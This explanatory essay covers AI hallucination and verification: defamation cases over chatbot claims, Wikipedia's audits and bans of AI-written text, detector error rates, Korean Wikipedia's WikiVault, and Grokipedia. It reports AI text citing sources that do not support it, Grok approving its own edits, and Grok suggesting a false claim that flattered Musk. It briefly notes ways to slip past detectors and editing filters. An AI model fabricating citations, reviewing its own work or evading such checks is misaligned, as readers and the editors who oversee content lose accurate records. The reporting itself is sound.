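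Starbuck has sued Meta and Google. He and Meta settled in August 2025 over a chatbot that had said he was at the Capitol riot, and under the agreement he now advises Meta on political bias in AI, according to Duffy, in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Google asked the court to dismiss his lawsuit, arguing that he had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and hadn't named anyone who was misled, according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*.

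On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, so it moves on to discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Google had relied on the Walters decision, but Adams replied that the Georgia court ruled after seeing evidence of what Riehl read and which warnings he received, and she had no such evidence yet. She also acknowledged that Starbuck may struggle to prove that other people received the 22 statements. Two strangers had asked him about claims they got from Google's AI, but he hasn't identified the strangers.

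The lack of a human author creates another difficulty. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, US courts look for that state of mind in the particular people responsible for the publication, such as a newspaper's reporter or editor. No one at Google wrote that Starbuck shot a man, so he has to show that someone responsible for the AI's output knew about the falsehoods and let them continue. His letters to the legal department are therefore important evidence.

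Keene is trying to prove the same thing. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case against Google proceed, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that after he complained in May 2025, Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI. An overview in June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina, and one in September called him a former drug kingpin. Google hadn't responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it, and no court has decided whether his allegations are true.

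A German regional court went further in the case of the two Munich publishers, holding that an AI Overview is Google's own statement because it evaluates and summarises other pages in new words. The court rejected Google's arguments that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, and it ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Each violation could cost up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*, which dates the judgment to 28 May 2026. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

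A person can complain under data protection law even if nobody else saw the false answer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third, alongside correct details about his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. European law requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and noyb argued that a small warning about mistakes doesn't meet this requirement.

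Unlike in a defamation case, Holmen doesn't have to prove that anyone else read the story. Getting it corrected is harder, because outsiders can't easily verify that a model has lost a piece of information. A different question might still bring it out. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order the company to adjust the model.

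A Wikipedia editor who writes a libel is legally responsible for it, but someone first has to find out who the editor is. In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects a website from being treated as the publisher of what its users write. John Seigenthaler could therefore have sued the man who linked him to the Kennedy assassinations, but probably not the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. Courts elsewhere can be tougher on the Foundation. In 2024 the Delhi High Court ordered it to disclose details of the editors behind an article that the Indian news agency ANI considered defamatory.

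It is less clear that Section 230 protects a company whose own model composes the statement. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case.

A chatbot may therefore do better than Wikipedia on this last condition. Someone it defames knows which company to sue, and the company can afford to pay. Someone defamed on Wikipedia may never learn the author's name, but Wikipedia's rules on living people let them get an unsourced accusation removed without a lawyer. Keene has known whom to blame since May 2025, but he says Google was still publishing false claims about him 16 months later.

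## What happens when AI-written text reaches Wikipedia

A chatbot's false claim becomes easier to police once someone pastes it into Wikipedia, where editors can review it like any other edit, but someone still has to check it. The argument's third premise is that language models reduce the work of writing plausible text more than the work of checking it. Wikipedia is a good place to test this because its editors apply the same sourcing rule to text from people and from models.

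### An audit of student articles

The most detailed evidence comes from Wiki Education, whose courses bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes how its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, used Pangram to check all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram is a commercial classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, not whether the passage is true. It flagged 178 articles, or 5.8%, none of them from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

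About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 articles by hand. They expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the articles, about 12, had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, typically because they cited real, relevant sources that did not support the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

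Because these sources existed, staff had to read them to find the problem. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, who look for AI text on Wikipedia, have had the same trouble. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French one was about a different organism.

Wiki Education judged that cleaning up the student articles took far longer than the students had probably spent making them. Staff moved recent work back into private drafts, cut other articles down to a few sentences and proposed some for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of those proposals, even though the staff considered the content entirely hallucinated. The organisation concluded that researching and writing the articles itself would have been quicker than verifying them. This directly supports the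 third premise, but it rests on the staff's impression, since the published account gives no timings for either job.

The audit is weaker evidence that AI text fails verification more often than human text. Staff checked only articles that the detector had flagged, knew which text was suspect, and had no comparison group of unflagged articles from the same courses. In the studies of Wikipedia biographies and medical journals, about one in four cited claims written by people also failed, but that rate can't be compared directly with the audit's, which counted articles rather than claims. Wiki Education doesn't say how many sentences had to fail for an article to count as a failure.

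Nearly every cited sentence failing is still far worse than one in four, and a difference in counting can't easily explain the gap. The students may account for part of it, since someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer without opening the sources might also have cited carelessly without a chatbot.

### What happened after the audit

From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they made them and emailed anyone whose text it flagged as AI-written. The system produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, but only 314 concerned live articles. Most of the others came from practice exercises. Of the 6,357 new editors in the autumn courses, 5% added flagged text to a live article. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25%.

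The warnings probably helped, but the 25% is an extrapolation, and there was again no comparison group. In its July 2026 update, Wiki Education reported that the flagged share of its students' contributions had peaked in spring 2025 and since fallen to just above 10%. It also acknowledged that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Students can disguise AI text with programs called humanizers, so better concealment could explain some of the decline.

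The students did find uses for chatbots that don't put unverified text into articles. In seven classes, 87% of 102 anonymous survey responses called AI helpful for their Wikipedia work. Students used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources and correct grammar. None reported using it to draft text, though students who had just been told not to might be reluctant to admit it.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem with footnotes. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) recounts a September 2026 panel at which Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a specific claim to a specific source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he had found some failure of verifiability in every flagged text from his courses, though one bad footnote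 in a long passage is enough to count as a failure.

### What slow checks do to a queue

A minority of difficult drafts can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose the reviewers have 100 hours a day between them and receive 300 drafts. At 15 minutes each, the drafts take 75 hours, so the reviewers fall behind if the difficult ones add more than 25 hours to that total.

Now suppose that 60 of the 300 are fluent AI drafts with real but mismatched footnotes, and that each takes 100 minutes to check. Those 60 take 100 hours and the other 240 take 60 hours, for a total of 160 hours. That is 60 hours more than the reviewers have each day, so after 30 days the backlog is 1,800 hours, or 18 days of everybody's time.

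The reviewers fall behind even though they receive no more drafts than before. Eighteen slow drafts, or 6% of the total, would be enough to push the day's work above 100 hours. If models also led people to submit more drafts, the backlog would grow faster.

The result depends heavily on how long a check takes. If software cut the time from 100 minutes to 40, the reviewers could just keep up with all 60 drafts. They could also keep up by checking less thoroughly, as tired volunteers are likely to do, but that would replace a backlog of drafts with errors in articles.

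### Good prose and careful contributors

Reviewers have always saved time by trusting some contributors more than others. Ross said at the panel that editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. This worked because a person usually had to read about a subject to write well about it.

Suppose nine in ten careful contributors write clear, neutral prose, but only two in ten careless ones do. Clear prose is then 4.5 times as common among the careful, and a reviewer who sees it can reasonably move on to the next draft. If the careless contributors start pasting in chatbot text, nine in ten of them may submit clear prose too. The reviewer then can't use the quality of the prose to tell the two groups apart and has to check the sources.

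Most of the edits that Wiki Education's staff reverted during the audit and afterwards had looked acceptable at first glance. Before ChatGPT, the hoaxes that lasted longest on Wikipedia were also the ones that looked most like proper articles, but hoaxers had to learn the conventions and do the formatting themselves.

Publicists benefit as well. Ross pointed out that promoting a person or product in Wikipedia's neutral tone once took real effort, and that a model removes that effort and lets the same person do it on a much larger scale. Chatbots also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles are now worth manipulating.

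### How much new text is AI-written

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles contain AI-written text. The study used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, each set to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. With those settings, the detectors flagged more than 5% of the new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. If the false-positive rate was still 1%, at least 4% of the new articles contained AI text, and probably more, because detectors miss some.

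The shares for German, French and Italian were lower. Editors in those languages may have used AI less, but the detectors may also have missed more of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that Binoculars caught only about 15% of the non-English AI text in their own test.

Later figures cover different kinds of text, so they can't be joined into one trend.

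| Text | Period | AI share | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English Wikipedia articles | August 2024 | Over 5% | Two detectors |
| New articles from Wiki Education's courses | 2022 to mid-2025 | 5.8% | Pangram |
| Contributions by Wiki Education's students | By July 2026 | Just above 10% | Pangram |
| New Korean Wikipedia articles made with one AI tool | May 2025 to February 2026 | 11.1% | Labels in the page history |
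| All web pages in a large public archive | August 2026 | About 24% | Two detectors, corrected for error |

The figure for the web comes from Visokay and colleagues' analysis of 5.1 million pages, old and new, and counts those that a model wrote or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, which include Wikimedia's, and 27.5% on the least linked, such as those of small businesses. Wikipedia's editors also encounter AI-generated text as a possible source. French Wikipedia already has more than 30,000 references to largely AI-generated news sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026).

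### What a detector's flag is worth

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags one in every hundred human texts. People easily mistake this for a 1% chance that any given flag is wrong, but that chance depends on how common AI text is. If a share *p* of the drafts is AI-written, the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of flags that are right is

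*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 10,000 drafts, assuming that the detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

| AI-written drafts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

A flag from the same detector is probably wrong when AI text is rare and almost certainly right when it is common. A patroller who runs the detector on an article from 2019 should therefore expect any flag to be false.

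Visokay and colleagues found that a detector's uncorrected flags greatly overstated the amount of AI text in the years before ChatGPT, when there was hardly any. Pew Research Center compared two versions of the detector Pangram and found some of their largest disagreements on pages from that period. Pew considers Pangram suitable for tracking the overall share of AI text but not for deciding who wrote a particular page.

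The AI detector Pangram may have a false-positive rate well under 1% on finished Wikipedia prose. Researchers working with Wiki Education gave it student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, without the dates, and it classified all of them as human. It did worse on bibliographies and outlines, which mix sentences with lists and formatting, so Wiki Education turned off the email alerts for those exercises.

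### Wrongful accusations

When a detector wrongly flags a text as AI-generated, the writer can face an accusation they have no way to disprove. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a test of seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. The detectors unanimously labelled 18 essays AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89, so someone who kept trying detectors until one flagged an essay could have accused almost every writer. When the researchers had an AI model revise the essays, the detectors rated them as more human.

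The test dates from 2023, and newer detectors may be fairer. But English Wikipedia has many contributors whose first language isn't English, so even a small bias would affect a lot of people.

Detectors can also mistake a person's writing for a model's after the person has used AI to polish it slightly, according to *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025). Wiki Education's experience with the detector Pangram was more reassuring. Many participants said they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to correct their text. Grammarly's smallest corrections never triggered Pangram, but its more advanced writing features did. *WETBench* (2025) notes that earlier tests generally assumed an editor had asked a model for a whole article with a simple prompt, and it tests detectors on more specific editing tasks instead.

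A flag can correctly identify AI text but implicate someone who didn't add it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, told the September panel that some flags on her students' work came from AI text already in the articles they were editing.

Wiki Education avoids much of this trouble by checking the sources instead of trying to determine who wrote the text. It removes flagged text from live articles and asks the student to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph that supports it. If the student can, the text may return to the article, even if AI wrote it. A wrongly suspected student loses some time but can settle the matter with evidence, which would be impossible if they had to prove they wrote the text unaided. This also leaves the student to do the slow work of matching claims to sources.

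### From speedy deletion to a ban

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete certain AI-generated articles immediately, without the usual week of discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor who explained the change by saying that the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

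The rule applies to pages with unmistakable signs that nobody reviewed the model's output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user. 林 reports that a high detector score isn't a valid ground for speedy deletion. This protects people whose prose resembles a model's, but it also lets anyone escape the rule by reading the output once and deleting the telltale sentence.

As adopted in November 2025, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models stated only that editors should not use models to generate new articles "from scratch". It didn't mention adding a section to an existing article or rewriting one. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

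Wikipedia's editors replaced their earlier rule on 20 March 2026 with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about AI text were overwhelming editors. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Lebleu, the WikiProject AI Cleanup co-founder who proposed the ban, told Adair that an AI agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a person using a chatbot.

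The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate conditions. They may also ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing, provided that a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content. These changes were "refinements" in the text adopted in March, but by 27 March the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

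David Lovett, a veteran editor, thought the new rule was still too lenient. German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. That ban too allows AI translation, and it lets editors use AI for research and to find errors. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said newer models hallucinated less but the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

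A ban deters honest contributors who read the rules, but it doesn't help a reviewer tell whether a model wrote a particular draft. The March version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models notes that some people write like a model. It requires more than stylistic signs before anyone is sanctioned, and recommends checking whether the text follows the content policies. In doubtful cases, the reviewer therefore still has to open the sources and check the text against them.

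Software now catches some careless cases earlier. An edit filter has checked for possible AI text on English Wikipedia since December 2025. Since September 2026, the editing page has warned people who paste in text that still carries a chatbot's hidden metadata. Retyping the text, or first pasting it into a program that strips the metadata, would avoid the warning.

### Removal without a check

A volunteer could need weeks to check every contribution from someone who has pasted in hundreds of AI-generated paragraphs. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, in place by June 2026, lets editors revert such a person's additions to existing articles without reviewing each one. If the person is an article's only significant author, editors may also propose deleting the whole article.

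The guideline sets three conditions:

1. The contributor is blocked for using AI, is inactive, has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or is the subject of a noticeboard discussion that favoured removal.
2. If there is an active block, the contributor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
3. The text matches the timing and pattern of edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

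To apply the third condition, editors must work out when the person started using AI. They can generally leave alone anything from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. An article proposed for deletion stays up for five days, and then an uninvolved administrator confirms that it meets the conditions.

Under presumptive removal, editors can remove a cited claim without naming a specific problem with it, as they would usually have to, because a footnote from someone with a history of AI use is weak evidence that anyone read the source. Any editor can restore the text by taking responsibility for it, which means closely reviewing all of it and its sources and fixing any problems.

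This can save reviewers a lot of time. In the illustrative queue, suppose reviewers could reject each of the 60 AI drafts in five minutes because their authors already had such a history. Those drafts would take five hours instead of 100, and the day's total would fall from 160 hours to 65.

The guideline makes removing AI text faster, but checking it is still slow, so the third premise still holds. Wikipedia copes partly by removing text without checking it. Some of that text will be true, and an inactive contributor may never learn that it is gone. Editors also have to investigate a person before they can use this shortcut, so it does little against someone who opens a new account for each article.

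### Errors in AI translations

AI can introduce errors even in translation, which seems safer because the facts and footnotes already exist in another language. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that one of these drafts, about the French noble family La Bourdonnaye, cited a particular page of a book for the family's origins. Lebleu looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family.

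Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad cases, and found more errors. Some articles had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences. The one on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs whose cited sources were unrelated. Even a reader who knows both languages could miss a swapped source by comparing the prose without checking the footnotes.

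The association advertised a job paying $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. At 20 articles, a translator working 40 hours would have two hours for each, including any checking of sources. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that it pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. He admitted that errors occur and said that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent.

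English Wikipedia's editors allowed the association's translators to continue, but decided to block any translator who receives four valid warnings within six months about content that fails verification and then adds more such content. Editors may delete a blocked translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. The association added a second language model to compare each translation with the original, alongside human review. Zimmermann said early results were good but agreed that using AI to check AI can fail.

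The general rules for translators also depend on human checking. Translators must be fluent enough in the languages concerned, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*. Under Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation, they may keep a model's raw output in their personal workspace or as a draft, but must immediately label it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages.

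### Korean Wikipedia's WikiVault

Korean Wikipedia instead built its own AI tool. One editor estimated that the site had about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors. A Korean editor developed the tool, WikiVault, with support from the local Wikimedia association. It can draft articles, but people use it almost entirely to translate them from English. It preserves the links and citations that a general-purpose chatbot might lose or scramble.

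WikiVault's designers made AI use visible and slightly inconvenient. Editors have to turn the tool on in their settings, a step meant to discourage people from creating articles in bulk and leaving others to clean up. A notice makes the user responsible for reviewing the result. The software also labels each WikiVault edit in the page history, so others can find these edits without a detector, although an editor could evade the label by copying the text elsewhere.

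*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, whose co-authors include a member of Wikimedia Korea, followed the tool's first ten months. Only 55 editors used it, but they created 7,607 articles, or 11.1% of all new ones, and contributed 27% of all added text. Nearly 80% of these editors had made more than 1,000 edits before first trying it. Wiki Education's students, by contrast, were mostly beginners.

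Even experienced editors didn't always review translations carefully. One compared the English article, WikiVault's translation and Google Translate's version before publishing. Another usually published at once and planned to review the translation later. Some editors assumed the English article's sources were sound, partly because they couldn't get them in Korea. An error in an English footnote could carry over into the Korean article without anyone checking the source.

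Other editors did not obviously make up for this. The researchers compared 4,360 new WikiVault articles with similar ones made without it. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer. In the week they were created, they were 14 percentage points more likely to have some text removed, which could reflect careful pruning by their own authors or repairs by others. The following week, despite their length, they were about two points less likely to be edited by a person. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether WikiVault's articles contained more errors than the rest of Korean Wikipedia.

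Reviewers on Korean Wikipedia fell behind, much as in the illustrative queue. One administrator counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Editors set up a separate category for WikiVault's articles and a team to work through them, but the backlog persisted. One contributor feared that frustrated editors would demand a complete ban on AI and proposed limiting WikiVault instead. On 23 February 2026, after a public discussion, Korean Wikipedia capped how often each editor could use the tool in a day.

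## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written and checked by a model

Korean Wikipedia capped WikiVault because people couldn't review its articles as fast as editors could make them. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, avoids that bottleneck by using a language model, Grok, both to write articles and to accept or reject changes. Its articles often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok".

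A private chatbot answer has no public page, often has no footnotes and gets no outside review, so it is hard to tell which of these gaps matters most. Grokipedia has public pages and footnotes but no independent reviewer, which helps to show what publication and citation achieve without independent review. The comparison is imperfect because xAI also allows sources that Wikipedia discourages, and Musk has strong views about what Wikipedia gets wrong. A bad article therefore isn't always the result of a missing reviewer.

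### Copied, rewritten and expanded

According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grokipedia's coverage fits that description, as it favors popular pages. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, sorted Wikipedia's pages into four bands by page views and found that, other things being equal, a page in the highest band had an 83% chance of having a Grokipedia counterpart, compared with 0.5% in the lowest.

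Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of them within three days. They found that 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia, and the text of these was usually very close to the original. Some articles without the notice were copies too. The one on the Mejia power station in India reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

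In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (PNAS, 2026), Mohammadi and Yasseri compared a smaller set of matched articles. They started with the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles and found 17,790 counterparts on Grokipedia, which they downloaded in November 2025. They combined eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style into one score. The scores fell into two clusters, with 34% of the pairs closely alike and 66% clearly different. Early versions of the preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi's *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), used a smaller sample.

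| Average per article | Wikipedia, similar pairs | Grokipedia, similar pairs | Wikipedia, different pairs | Grokipedia, different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5,062 | 5,125 | 6,915 | 8,983 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 | 21 | 35 | 21 |

Mohammadi and Yasseri attribute the differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia mainly to the rewritten articles. That is right for length and reading level but not for references, since even Grokipedia's near-copies of Wikipedia articles have over a third fewer references per 1,000 words. A reader checking a sentence may therefore find fewer references than on the Wikipedia page it came from.

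Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia. This seems to contradict the PNAS result, but they counted total citations across nearly the whole site, and Grokipedia's articles are longer. The PNAS sample consists of Wikipedia's most-edited articles, which probably have unusually many footnotes.

Copying from Wikipedia makes Grokipedia's accuracy harder to interpret. Wikipedia's volunteers may have checked a paragraph before Grokipedia copied it, so its accuracy is poor evidence that Grok's fact-checking works. The comparisons also cover the site's first weeks. It has since grown to more than six million articles, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) observe in *Epistemic Substitution* that more recent versions seem to rely less on Wikipedia's text.

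### Asking the author for a correction

Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can select a passage that contains an error and suggest a change through a form. Grok approves or rejects each suggestion, and each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. An approved suggestion changes the page for all later readers, unlike an objection typed into a private chat.

Grok reviewed suggested edits quickly at first. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites research by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism that found a median wait of about three minutes for a decision. In DiResta and Robertson's own sample, Grok had approved 76.5% of the suggestions labelled as factual updates, but this rate does not show whether the approved suggestions were correct.

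CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports the Tow Center's finding that Grok was soon submitting more than three-quarters of the suggested edits to Grokipedia. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. In one case, it suggested that a congresswoman's article mention her refusal to appear with a Fox News host, then rejected the suggestion as too minor.

Falsehoods are harder to recognise than trivia. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. A batch released the day before mentioned him several times. According to CJR, Grok's suggestions seem to draw on trending topics and news on Musk's social network X. If Grok also relies on X when it reviews a suggestion, it may repeat the mistake, whereas a person could check the files.

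Grokipedia's log of decisions on suggested edits has proved unreliable. DiResta and Robertson found signs that xAI rewrote much of the encyclopedia on 14 March 2026. Each suggestion was attached to a particular passage, and when the passage changed, the software relabelled many approved suggestions as rejected. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved suggestions from launch week. Nine are now marked as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes. A public feed of edits across the site also disappeared between January and March.

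Around 24 April, Grok stopped deciding on readers' suggestions. DiResta and Robertson noticed that suggestions had been waiting for weeks and tested the system with an easy one, that SpaceX had gone public in June. They got no answer, and neither had other readers who had already suggested the same thing. Among 34,519 pages with at least one suggestion, the researchers found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still in review.

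They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April to check whether Grok was still changing articles without logging it. None of the text had changed. On Wikipedia, they could have checked this in a few clicks using the page history.

The freeze lasted about five months. On 30 September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was again checking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. In November, Adair found that articles were still often out of date. On Wikipedia, anyone who spots an error can usually fix it, even on the many obscure pages that go five months without a careful reader.

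### Whose ratings of the sources?

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias' citations using the list in which Wikipedia's editors rate sources. Sources rated generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while those rated generally unreliable made up 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively. At least one blacklisted source appeared in 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles and 5.5% of the Grokipedia articles.

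That ninefold difference is partly due to length, because an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. A Grokipedia citation was nearly four times as likely as a Wikipedia citation to lead to a blacklisted site. Combined with twice as many citations, that higher rate would account for most of the gap between articles.

Using Wikipedia's own ratings also favours Wikipedia. Its editors choose sources with those ratings in mind, and its software blocks links to blacklisted sites, so the comparison partly measures how well each encyclopedia follows Wikipedia's rules. If the editors have unfairly rejected conservative outlets, Grokipedia would score worse for citing those outlets even where their reporting was right. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, though he did this research independently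 of it.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using scores from outside Wikipedia that combine several expert ratings of news sites. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. On this measure, Grokipedia's share of good sources was 22% lower than Wikipedia's, compared with 39% lower on the editors' list. The two sets of ratings cover different sites, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the difference is real but smaller than the editors' list indicates. The lowest-scoring sites were three times as common on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, though they made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations.

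Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations, and someone who distrusts Wikipedia's editors may distrust the experts too. A few sources hardly need a rating, such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Grokipedia cited 42 times and Wikipedia never cited. But 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

Grokipedia also cited 1,050 conversations between users and Grok. In one, a user asked the chatbot to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cited the reply as its source for a sentence about how his government handled a food contamination scandal. The sentence may be true, but the footnote leads only to more text from the model that wrote the article.

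### How accurate the articles are

None of these figures is an error rate. A disreputable website can give the right date, and a reputable source may not contain the claim it is cited for, as Wiki Education's audit of student articles showed. Triedman and Mantzarlis left it to later research to check whether the citations support the claims. Dolan (2026), in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*, points out that the PNAS study's similarity measures can't detect hallucinations either.

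PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, looked at Grokipedia passages that differ from Wikipedia, where mistakes are more likely to be Grok's own. It found additions that had no references or that the cited sources didn't support, as well as misleading or opinionated claims. Grokipedia had also often removed context. These findings show what kinds of fault to expect, but not how common they are.

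Adair, who created PolitiFact and now teaches journalism, checked what Grokipedia had written about him. One article merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other was about him alone, and he found 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Only seven seemed to be entirely invented, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors. At Grokipedia's rate it would have had four, so length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The count covers only one biography and was made by its subject, who knows the facts better than an outside checker could.

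Some of Grokipedia's errors come from its sources. DiResta found that her original entry falsely accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The source was a commentator she considers a crank. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has become one of its critics, also traced several inaccuracies to bad sources. In *Grokipedia*, his review of the first version, he concludes that the model lacks the judgement to question a source that conflicts with others.

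In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tested accuracy on a larger scale. They took the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also had a Grokipedia page and had a language model write its own versions from memory. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them, first against Wikipedia and then against a list of vetted websites. The articles written from memory were more factual than Grokipedia's.

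That is an awkward result for an encyclopedia that claims to fact-check its articles, but the researchers were testing their own system against a rival. The check against Wikipedia would also count Grokipedia's corrections of Wikipedia's mistakes as errors. In the check against other websites, the second model was given at most three pages per subject. Those pages may not have covered the obscure details in Grokipedia's long articles, so a claim the model couldn't confirm wasn't necessarily false.

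Publication did help people find errors. Adair could count the mistakes in his biography, and DiResta could see where the accusation against her came from. Robby Starbuck had no such page to check when he tried to find out what Google's AI had output about him to other users. But a Grokipedia reader who has proved that a footnote is worthless still needs the model that wrote the sentence to approve a correction, while a Wikipedia editor with the same proof can delete the sentence directly.

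### Speed, length and the charge of bias

The strongest argument for Grokipedia is that it can cover subjects that volunteers never get around to. Grok answers suggestions in three minutes, while new Wikipedia articles wait in a long queue for the new pages patrol. Grokipedia also gained about five million articles in its first nine months. This speed is valuable only as long as xAI keeps the system running and Grok's decisions are mostly right.

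Longer articles can also be more informative. Adair found his own Grokipedia article tedious (it explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times), but he thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from it. Wikipedia's short biography of him emphasises trivial events in his career and includes no criticism of his work, while Grok was good at finding details on little-known websites. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the example of the actress Ellen David. Wikipedia summarised her career in one very long sentence listing her films, whereas Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table.

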